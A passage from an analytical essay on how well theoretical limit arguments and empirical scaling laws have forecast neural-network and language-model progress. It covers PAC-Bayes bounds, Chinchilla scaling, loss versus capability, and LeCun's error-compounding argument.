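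Theorists also disagree about how much of the inductive bias comes from the training method. In the linear example, it all comes from gradient descent and its starting point. Neyshabur and colleagues reasoned similarly about networks when they wrote that most exact fits would predict terribly. Wilson disputes this, citing experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fit the training data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. If random fits do predict that well, then fits that predict well must be far more common among the possible weights than fits that predict badly, and almost any training method would find a good one. Drawing weights at random is impractical for large problems, however, so the evidence for large networks is indirect.

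Neither view explains why good fits take up so much of the parameter space, and more of it as networks grow. Wilson calls this a fascinating open question. The two views also don't explain how networks find useful features so efficiently. A network can learn that two photographs of faces turned at the same angle are similar even when their pixels have little in common. Results about fixed features, like those in the linear examples, can't explain how it learns this.

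### Preferences instead of restrictions

The shared weights of the postal network were a hard inductive bias, because the network had to apply the same weights to every part of the image. A designer could make this bias soft by starting from a fully connected network and penalising differences between the weights for different parts, so that training could still introduce differences where they helped to fit the data. Wilson argues that soft biases explain most of the supposed mysteries of large networks, because a flexible model with a strong enough preference for simple solutions learns a complex one only when the data require it.

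His penalised curves work this way, and one of degree 150 can fit pure noise exactly. He also describes networks for molecules, whose properties don't change when the molecule rotates. Giving a network a soft preference for this symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry in, and a soft preference worked much better on data where a symmetry held only approximately.

The kind of penalty can change which model a method favours. Wilson cites a well-known 2006 textbook in which a Bayesian method for choosing among polynomials favours one of intermediate degree, as the U-shaped curve would suggest. The textbook treated all powers of x alike. Wilson writes that with a stronger preference for low powers, the same method could have favoured a polynomial of any degree, however high.

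Geman and colleagues were right in 1992 that learning from limited data requires assumptions, but designers do not have to specify every assumption themselves.

### Bounds that reward simplicity

A generalisation bound can take such preferences into account. Before seeing any data, give each rule h a share P(h), so that the shares add up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

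test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If all N rules get equal shares, this reduces to the simple bound with ln N. The shares can also be unequal, and a natural choice is to halve a rule's share for every extra bit in its shortest description. A rule that takes B bits to describe then has ln(1/P(h)) = 0.69B, however many rules the program could have chosen.

For the program with a million switches and 10,000 examples, the simple bound added 589 percentage points. If training ends with a rule that a programmer can compress to 1,000 bits, the added term falls to 19 points. If the labels came from coin tosses and the program memorised them, the rule has to contain all 10,000 results, which takes about 10,000 bits. The added term is then 59 points, which is vacuous. Unlike a bound based on VC dimension, this one differs between the two runs, which Zhang and colleagues'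 experiment with random labels showed to be necessary.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999, apply the same idea to a probability distribution Q over rules, such as the one produced by randomly varying a network's weights around their trained values. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P, the distribution chosen in advance. If a network works equally well anywhere in a large region of weights, the weights don't have to be specified precisely, so KL(Q‖P) is small.

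The bounds of 16% to 22% that Dziugaite and Roy computed in 2017 were of this type. They were the first informative bounds for networks with more weights than examples. The approach was much older. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained small networks to keep both their errors and the information in their weights low. Around 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units by testing how far each weight could move before the training error rose. That test fails in a large network because a single weight often makes no noticeable difference. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to search for the cloud with the lowest bound. They noted that VC bounds for the same kind of images become vacuous at 72 hidden units. They still wrote that they could not entirely explain how well the networks generalised.

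The bounds have since become tighter. Wilson reports a 2022 bound of 16.6%, with 95% confidence, on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first informative bounds for such models. They treated each document as one example. This left so few examples that they had to compress the models severely, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. The bounds were better for larger models.

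In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents as examples, which gave them 1.2 trillion. After rounding each weight to two bits, they had enough examples to get informative bounds for LLaMA2 models, which people were using in practice. The upper bound on how often a model's first guess for the next token is wrong was 47.5% for the model with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for the one with 70 billion.

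The larger model therefore has the worse guarantee, although it fits the data better. By a rough calculation at two bits per weight, the added term is about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one, a difference that outweighs the better fit. Anyone who took these bounds as predictions would expect the larger model to do worse, repeating the mistake of the 1990s. The guarantee also covers only new continuations of passages in the dataset, and does not apply to entirely new passages.

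Researchers who choose the best model for a given amount of computing power usually increase the data along with the weights. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models with about twenty training tokens per weight, which is close to the best ratio for this purpose. They measured loss in nats, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens costs about 11 nats. Leaving out small terms, their bound on the average loss over new tokens is

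training loss + C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss,

where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and C is the information in the weights, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. The rounding loss is the increase in training loss from storing each weight in a few bits. At three bits per weight and twenty tokens per weight, C is about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the added terms then come to about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2. The guarantee is far better than guessing, but the real difference between training and test loss is extremely small, so most of the 1.8 nats is slack.

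The variation and the rounding loss both shrink as models grow, so the bound improves with size. The largest term, C·ln V, stays the same if every weight takes the same number of bits. Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimated the information in the weights from how much the loss falls during training. This estimate grows only with about the square root of the number of weights, so C would shrink too. It gave looser bounds than counting bits for the models they tested, but they project that it would give tighter ones starting somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights. They acknowledge that it is evidence that the models are simple but doesn't explain why.

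These models are not overparameterised if each token counts as an example, because twenty tokens per weight satisfies even Widrow's old rule of ten examples per weight. But if each document counts as one example, modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than examples. The rule has no definition of an example for data in which the examples depend on one another.

### Did the theory fail?

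Wilson writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The bound with unequal shares dates from the 1980s and PAC-Bayes from the 1990s, and in 1995 the physicist David MacKay described fitting more parameters than data points as common practice among Bayesians. In Wilson's view, the field relied on measures such as VC dimension, which count everything a model could fit, and neglected tools that account for what it is likely to fit. He notes that Zhang and colleagues, who repeated their call for rethinking in an expanded version of their paper five years later, gave PAC-Bayes a single sentence.

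In *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) argues that the classical theory did fail. He quotes Vapnik's two requirements for a theory of learning, that it rest on uniform convergence and that effective methods control capacity. Together, these are meant to ensure that a model's error on new data is close to its training error. But a network that fits its training data exactly has zero training error whatever its test error, so the training error gives no information about how well the network will do on new data.

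Belkin's best argument uses deliberately corrupted labels. Suppose there are two classes, and coin tosses decide 80% of the labels in both training and testing. No model can then get the test error below 40%, and guessing gives 50%. A bound of this kind adds a term to the training error, which is zero for a model that fits every training label. To be useful, the bound would need a term between 40 and 50 percentage points. Bounds are rarely that precise, and the same formula would also have to give a small term for clean labels. Yet kernel methods that fitted every noisy label still predicted well in such tests.

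This is also a problem for the bounds Wilson prefers. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong at random. A rule that fits them all has to encode which ones are wrong, and by information theory that takes at least 0.72 bits per example. The bound with unequal shares then adds at least 50 percentage points, however large the dataset. A sharper version, like the one Dziugaite and Roy used, gives about 39%, which is still almost twice the lowest possible error of 20%. Short descriptions can account for a network that learns clean labels, but they can't show that memorising noise is nearly harmless. Bartlett and colleagues did prove this for linear models, by a direct calculation, and *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* later derived the same kind of result from its restricted form of uniform convergence.

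A third position is that the number of parameters was the wrong thing to count. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined the decision trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent. In the experiment with trees, Belkin and colleagues first added parameters by giving a single tree more leaves. When that tree could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more trees. Error followed an ordinary curve as either leaves or trees were added, and the second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from leaves to trees. By switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it.

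Curth and colleagues then replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. All these methods predict a weighted combination of the training labels. For a given input, the effective number is the sum of the squared weights on those labels, multiplied by the number of training examples. A method that averages the k most similar of n examples has n/k effective parameters. The model with 10,001 parameters and one wrong label has only about 2 effective parameters on new inputs, but 100 on its training inputs, where it reproduces every label. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped. They deliberately left out deep networks. Their measure also requires a trained model, so it can't be used to decide in advance how large a model to build.

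The 2026 forum posts don't settle the matter either. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* still calls the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older approaches, including PAC-Bayes. That is too harsh on PAC-Bayes, whose bounds do distinguish real labels from random ones. In the comments, one reader suggests that singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, had already explained why large networks generalise, because simple functions take up more of the space of weights and training finds them first. Others reply that the theory describes Bayesian averaging rather than gradient descent, and that it shows networks are strongly biased towards some solutions but not why those solutions are good.

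Wilson is right that by 1999 the mathematics gave no reason to reject a network for its number of weights, and Belkin is right that the best-known measures of capacity could not explain why successful networks worked. For forecasting, it matters more that every informative bound described here depends on properties of a trained network, such as its compressed size. A researcher in 1995 could not have used any of these bounds to predict how well a network ten times larger would do.

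### When data run short

The old worry about overfitting still applies in some conditions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a language model with plenty of computing power but little text. They cite estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3% a year. To simulate a future shortage of text, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens, repeating the same text several times.

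With the usual settings, too many passes through the text or too many weights raised the loss on new text. The model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, even after Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size. Textbooks of the 1990s described this pattern.

The remedy was weight decay, which Vapnik had proposed in 1991. Its strength is usually set to 0.1 for language models. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about thirty times the usual value. With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew, following roughly 3.43 + 0.05/N, where N is the number of weights in billions. They point out that this agrees with the theory of overparameterised regression.

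Averaging separately trained models helped even more. An average of three models with 300 million weights each beat 3.43, the projected limit for a single model of any size. So with the same data and network design, having more weights caused overfitting under one training method but not under another. Following the old advice to choose the smaller network would have avoided the worst result but also missed the best ones.

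### Five checks for a limit argument

The pessimists of the 1990s reasoned from correct theorems to a wrong expectation in several steps, and each step suggests a question to ask about any limit argument before basing a forecast on it. A bad answer means that the theorem gives the conclusion little support and a forecaster needs other evidence, though the conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

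1. Are people reading an upper bound as a prediction? Vapnik's formula gives a bound of roughly 91% for the postal network, which misread 5.1% of the digits.

2. Are they taking the worst case as typical? On one of Cohn and Tesauro's tasks, the error fell far faster than the worst-case bound.

3. Is the measured quantity the one that matters? Engineers counted weights, but in 1996 Bartlett proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights and not on their number.

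4. Does the forecast assume that data, computing power, training methods and surrounding tools will stay as they are? Geman and colleagues expected training sets to stay too small, but twenty years later entrants in the ImageNet contest had 1.2 million labelled photographs.

5. Are people discounting contrary measurements? The belief that oversized networks generalise poorly was still conventional wisdom in 2000, four years after Lawrence and colleagues published their results on recognising faces.

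## 1993 to 2026: forecasts from measured scaling curves

An engineer can estimate how a large network will perform by training several small ones and extending the trend. This method needs no measure of capacity and no theorem about every possible source of data. Vapnik co-wrote an early account of it at Bell Laboratories, where he was developing his capacity theory.

### A prediction to justify three weeks of training

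Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to know which of many designs deserved a long training run on a large set of digits. Comparing the candidates on a small sample could mislead them, because a design that is ahead with 10,000 examples may fall behind with more than 15,000. They therefore modelled how both errors change as the number of training examples, l, grows:

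test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

As the training set size l grows, test error falls and training error rises, because a larger set is harder to fit. Both approach the same value, a, and they always sum to 2a. Their difference is 2b/l^α, a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

Suppose a network has a training error of 2% and a test error of 10% with 1,000 examples. With 4,000 examples, the training error is 4% and the test error is 8%. The two errors add up to 12% in both cases, and the floor is half of that, 6%. Quadrupling the data halved the difference between the errors from 8 points to 4, so α is 1/2. With 64,000 examples, the difference should be 1 point and the test error 6.5%.

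For linear rules that separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, measurements on up to 2,560 images gave excellent predictions for training sets as large as 15,360. Cortes and colleagues also applied the method to a practical case, a new version of LeNet, their network for postal digits, with more groups of units that share weights. Training it on all 60,000 images would take three weeks. From three smaller training sets, they predicted that its test error would be less than half the old network's. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured errors agreed well with the prediction, although they show the comparison only on a graph.

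Vapnik's bound had been vacuous for the earlier postal network, so the curve was a far better forecasting tool. Calculations from statistical physics supported the power law for simple networks, with α between 1/2 and 1, but nobody had proved that the line would stay straight for a network like LeNet. Cortes and colleagues also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, and they knew of no theory that explained this.

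### Power laws for deep networks

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu repeated the exercise with modern networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error followed a power law in the amount of data in all four fields, but the exponents were only about 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at an exponent of 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much at 0.07. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

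*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) then measured how a language model's loss in predicting the next token depends on its size, training data and computing power. When nothing else was in short supply, loss fell as a power of each quantity, with exponents of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.05 for computing power. Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the computing power lowered it by about 11%.

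The method's best-known success came three years later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction, made shortly after the training run began, was accurate, and no generalisation bound has produced a comparable one.

### How to divide the computing power

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small model on more. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using additional computation mostly to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, the model would be 5.5 times larger and train on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years were also big relative to the amount of text they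 trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about the same amount of text.

The 2020 paper warned of a conflict in its own recipe. If tokens grow that slowly, the data curve implies that loss can fall only in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.026, while the compute curve predicts an exponent of −0.05, so the two can't both hold indefinitely. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the curves would meet at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down by then.

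Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is a floor for the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become. The second term is the cost of a limited model and the third the cost of limited data. The formula implies that size and data should grow at about the same rate, and the best balance at the budgets they considered was roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

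To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The table shows the formula's results for both models and for a training run with a hundred times Chinchilla's computation.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
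| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's budget | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, so making it larger would have helped little. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 67.5% against Gopher's 60%.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the first recipe's error on how the earlier experiments handled the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Training works best if the steps shrink towards the end of the run, on a schedule that matches its length. The 2020 experiments used one long schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through, before the steps had shrunk, as the result of a shorter run. This made training on less text look worse than it was, which distorted the comparison between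 adding text and adding parameters.

Other causes probably mattered more than the schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the first recipe and traced its disagreement with Hoffmann and colleagues' result to three problems. The 2020 paper had left out the computation in the last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model, had used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and had not adjusted the training settings to each model's size. Correcting all three gave Hoffmann and colleagues' result even without the careful schedule. These problems had distorted the results for small models most, and forecasters extend the curve from those results.

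The mistake went uncorrected for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, suggests this was partly because the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge.

The replacement formula was also flawed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted it to data recovered from the 2022 paper's graphs and got a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two versions predict losses for Chinchilla itself that differ by only about 0.04. But the original puts Chinchilla 0.25 above the floor and the refit puts it 0.16 above, so a curve can fit every existing model and still give a poor estimate of how much improvement is left.

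### Language models and the capacity bounds

If each token counts as an example, a language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has more examples than parameters, so it isn't overparameterised as the image networks were. It also doesn't interpolate its training data, because the same words can have many continuations, which keeps its training loss far above zero.

Such a model also trains on most passages only once or a few times. The first time, it predicts each token before it has trained on that passage, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text. A theorist in 1995 who accepted tokens as examples could have expected the small gap between training and test loss. The success of these models therefore doesn't refute the capacity bounds as a description of real networks the way the image networks did. The bounds also didn't predict how low the loss would go, or what a model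 with a low loss could do.

### Loss is not ability

The formula predicts loss, which few users care about. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss can forecast how strong the model will be at that point, but it doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was lead author on the 2020 paper.

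His examples show how large the omission is. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which was trained to reason at length, but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

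OpenAI's own figures show the same thing over time. In November 2026 its chief scientist published its models' losses on a fixed set of the company's code in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though the models were released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet models became much more capable in that period. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of abilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

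In 2026 the pattern reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that the indices of ability did not speed up to match. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the faster fall is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the set of code is small.

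Loss and ability tend to improve together over longer periods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived performance. It is harder to know which ability arrives at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted this. In its post, OpenAI expects what overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) calls "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but this forecast is too vague to score.

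### Changing exponents, scarce text and better methods

The exponents vary with the training text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts them from the text's statistical properties, and gets 0.17 to 0.20 for a collection of simple stories and 0.12 to 0.17 for Wikipedia articles. Measurements on small transformers mostly fell in or near those ranges. Forecasts also depend on which experiments are used to fit the curve. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns against fitting to too narrow a range of tokens per parameter.

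Text is also running short. At the growth rates Kim and colleagues cite, Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe requires about twice as much text each year, while the supply of web text hardly grows. Developers can repeat text or generate more with models, but the curves from 2020 and 2022 mostly describe training on fresh text.

Better algorithms cause the largest errors in the other direction, because a curve describes the methods its makers used. In his December 2026 statement, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that because this is true only of most of the models, the strongest may have used more. Kaplan still calls computing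 power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. A forecaster who knew the scaling law and the budget exactly, but assumed fixed methods, would therefore overestimate the computing power needed three years later by a factor of 216. The rate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for pretraining, and gets 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 by including later stages of training and following the most efficient models.

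Algorithmic progress and scale are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even do harm in small training runs, but help more as the runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a method reduces the compute needed by a tenth at 10²⁰ operations and by three quarters at 10²⁵. Researchers who test ideas only on small models would discard this method.

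### Small exponents as a wall

The same curves can support pessimism. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare a language model with a computer simulation, such as a weather model, whose error shrinks as its grid becomes finer. Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random sampling, has an exponent of 1/2, so cutting its error by a factor of ten takes 100 times the resources, which scientists already consider a large increase. With an exponent of 0.1, which is higher than the 2020 figures for language models, the same improvement takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05 for computing power, it takes 10²⁰ times.

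They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure". In their view, more resources still help, because the exponents are still positive, but reaching that reliability would take an impractical amount.

The arithmetic is right, and the exponents were measured on ordinary text rather than taken from worst-case bounds, so the argument avoids two of the mistakes of the 1990s. It is much weaker on whether loss is the quantity that matters. Coveney and Succi partly concede this. They call loss "slippery and ill-defined", and note that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often has no consequences, particularly in reasoning that the model can revise.

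Large changes in ability have come with small changes in loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Loss therefore fell by one sixth, much less than the nine tenths Coveney and Succi ask for. Reinforcement learning also contributed to the mathematics, which is another reason not to infer ability from loss.

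Loss also has a floor above zero, because even a perfect model of language couldn't be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". No amount of computing power could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because 0.97 is below the estimated floor. By contrast, a simulation's error can approach zero, because the equation it solves has an exact answer.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply to this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They accept for the sake of argument that the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 1/3, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' figures for size and data. But the floor doesn't shrink, so it makes up a growing share of the total loss as models grow, and the effective exponent of the total drops below 0.1 again. They also argue that a numerical method is normally considered defective if its error doesn't vanish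 with unlimited resources.

Their calculation is correct, but it measures the total loss when it should measure only the part that a better model could remove. Between Chinchilla and a model trained with a hundred times the computing power, the effective exponent of the total loss is about 0.014, yet the removable part falls by half. The exponent would be zero both if models had reached the lowest possible loss and if they had stopped improving before reaching it. Their point about computing requirements still holds in a weaker form, since cutting the removable part by a factor of ten would take roughly five million times the computing power with the methods of 2022.

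The reply also repeats the oldest mistake in this history, which is to treat a bound as a prediction. It cites a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data really vary. Succi and colleagues call this a lower bound, then conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. That doesn't follow, because a lower bound on the exponent implies only that loss falls at least that fast. They put d at about 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, but the exponent measured for parameters in 2020 was nearly twice that.

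In the 2025 paper, Coveney and Succi also cite a result by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo that any large enough dataset contains a great many meaningless correlations. Coveney and Succi infer that these overwhelm the true correlations as the data grow. But the presence of meaningless correlations in the data doesn't show that a model learns them in training, just as the existence of many bad ways to fit an image dataset didn't show that training would find one. A model that relied on meaningless correlations would do badly on new text, and loss on new text has kept falling.

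The argument also assumes that methods will not improve. If efficiency kept increasing sixfold each year, it would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰ in about 13 years and 10²⁰ in about 26, without any larger computers. This extrapolation has all the weaknesses of the others, but methods have become more efficient every year so far.

Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5 as a huge model that made no substantial gains in mathematics and science. They knew of contrary evidence and mention that o3 had taken another route, but they restrict their argument to language models without o3's kind of training. They consider it highly unlikely that systems built from language models will escape the problem. They also suggest a way out, in which a model proposes answers and other components check them. A reliable checker would let the system's error rate fall without a matching fall in the model's loss, which considerably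 weakens the case for calling the problem "intractable". Their argument still gives a sound reason to expect that pretraining alone, with fixed methods, will not cut loss tenfold.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a broader case three years earlier in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips might, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He expected that reliable systems would need to combine networks with the explicit manipulation of symbols, as in ordinary computer programs.

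Both warnings about scaling laws were reasonable. The 2020 recipe was shown to be wrong within weeks of the essay, and loss has proved a poor guide to particular abilities. But abilities can exceed what the loss curves suggest as well as fall short of it. Marcus expected them to fall short, and from late 2024 they were well above the curves.

He has defended the essay in two ways. In a November 2024 post titled *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*, he pointed to reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains than before. OpenAI's figures give this some support, since its models' loss barely changed from 2023 to 2025. But GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, so the flat stretch may partly reflect the model sizes OpenAI chose to build. Plotting the same graph against computing power, as Raschka would like, would help settle this.

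In July 2025 Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the newest models owed much of their progress to running computer code alongside a neural network, the kind of combination he had recommended. If "deep learning" means a network without such tools, their success doesn't count against him. But his earlier essay didn't state that definition as a condition of any forecast, and it gave no date, test or probability. Its title would have looked right from 2023 to 2025 and wrong in 2026 if read as a prediction about OpenAI's pretraining loss, and would have been wrong throughout if read as a prediction about what AI systems would be able to do.

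## 2022 to 2026: the argument that errors multiply with length

Yann LeCun saw theory count against his own networks in the 1990s, and he has since made one of the best-known limit arguments against language models. These models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and that every token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun set out the argument in a Twitter thread in March 2023, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("An autoregressive LLM always errs") reproduces. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer out of the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

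(1 − e)^n.

If e is 1%, the chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. It falls to one half at about 0.69/e tokens, or 69 here, so halving e only doubles that length. LeCun wrote that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are fluent but not autoregressive. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, traces the idea to a position paper he published in 2022. The post accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people run.

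The formula assumes that errors are independent, that e is the same for every token, and that no later token can correct an earlier error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

### Mistakes that cluster and mistakes that get fixed

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore proposes a model with two error rates, one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others are practically never wrong, the whole answer is correct 61% of the time. That chance still falls exponentially with the number of key tokens, so the distinction helps with longer texts only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length.

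Errors can also cluster. Suppose a model answers ten questions in 1,000 tokens each. It misunderstands one question and gets 10% of the tokens in that answer wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per token, but 90% of its answers are correct because all the errors are in the same answer.

The argument's most important assumption is that errors are permanent. If e is 1% but the model, or a program working with it, catches and repairs 99% of the errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting error. A 1,000-step task then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 0.004%. If only 90% of the errors are repaired, it succeeds 37% of the time. These repairs add little work, since only about ten steps in a thousand need to be redone.

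In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter pointed out that models that write out their reasoning sometimes correct their own wrong answers, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. The commenter thought this alone refuted LeCun. Razied, defending LeCun, replied that a model trained purely to imitate human text gets few examples of how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes. In a chess commentary, for example, it may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't, and then continue as if that were true. Teaching it to recover would take an enormous collection of models' mistakes with corrections, which Razied thought unlikely ever to exist.

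This was a reasonable objection to the models of 2023. Reinforcement learning has since supplied something close to the missing data, because the model trains on its own attempts and gets a reward when the final answer is right, including when it made a mistake along the way and recovered.

Razied also argued, more mathematically, that if a model's predictions differ at all from the true distribution of human text, the probability of its output under that distribution shrinks exponentially with length, relative to that of equally long, typical human text. The post's author answered that this doesn't make the output wrong, because a second human writer would also drift from the first one's habits and could still make sense.

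*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal treatment that leaves out recovery from errors. It measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and assumes that adding more tokens to both never brings them closer. That assumption is reasonable when the output has to match the reference throughout, but less suitable for a calculation. If a model writes "17 × 6 = 112, no, 102", the error stays in the text but the final answer is right.

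### Long calculations

Early experiments seemed to support LeCun. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, all of which require many dependent steps. GPT-4 got 59% of products right when both numbers had three digits, and almost none when both had four. They also proved that errors accumulate in long chains of steps, assuming recovery is rare compared with new errors.

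A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a correct chain goes wrong at each step with probability ε, and a chain that has gone wrong returns to the right track with probability c. Over a long task, the probability of being right settles at

c / (c + ε).

If ε is 1%, this is zero when recovery is impossible, 50% when c is also 1%, and 95% when c is 20%. It no longer depends on the length of the task.

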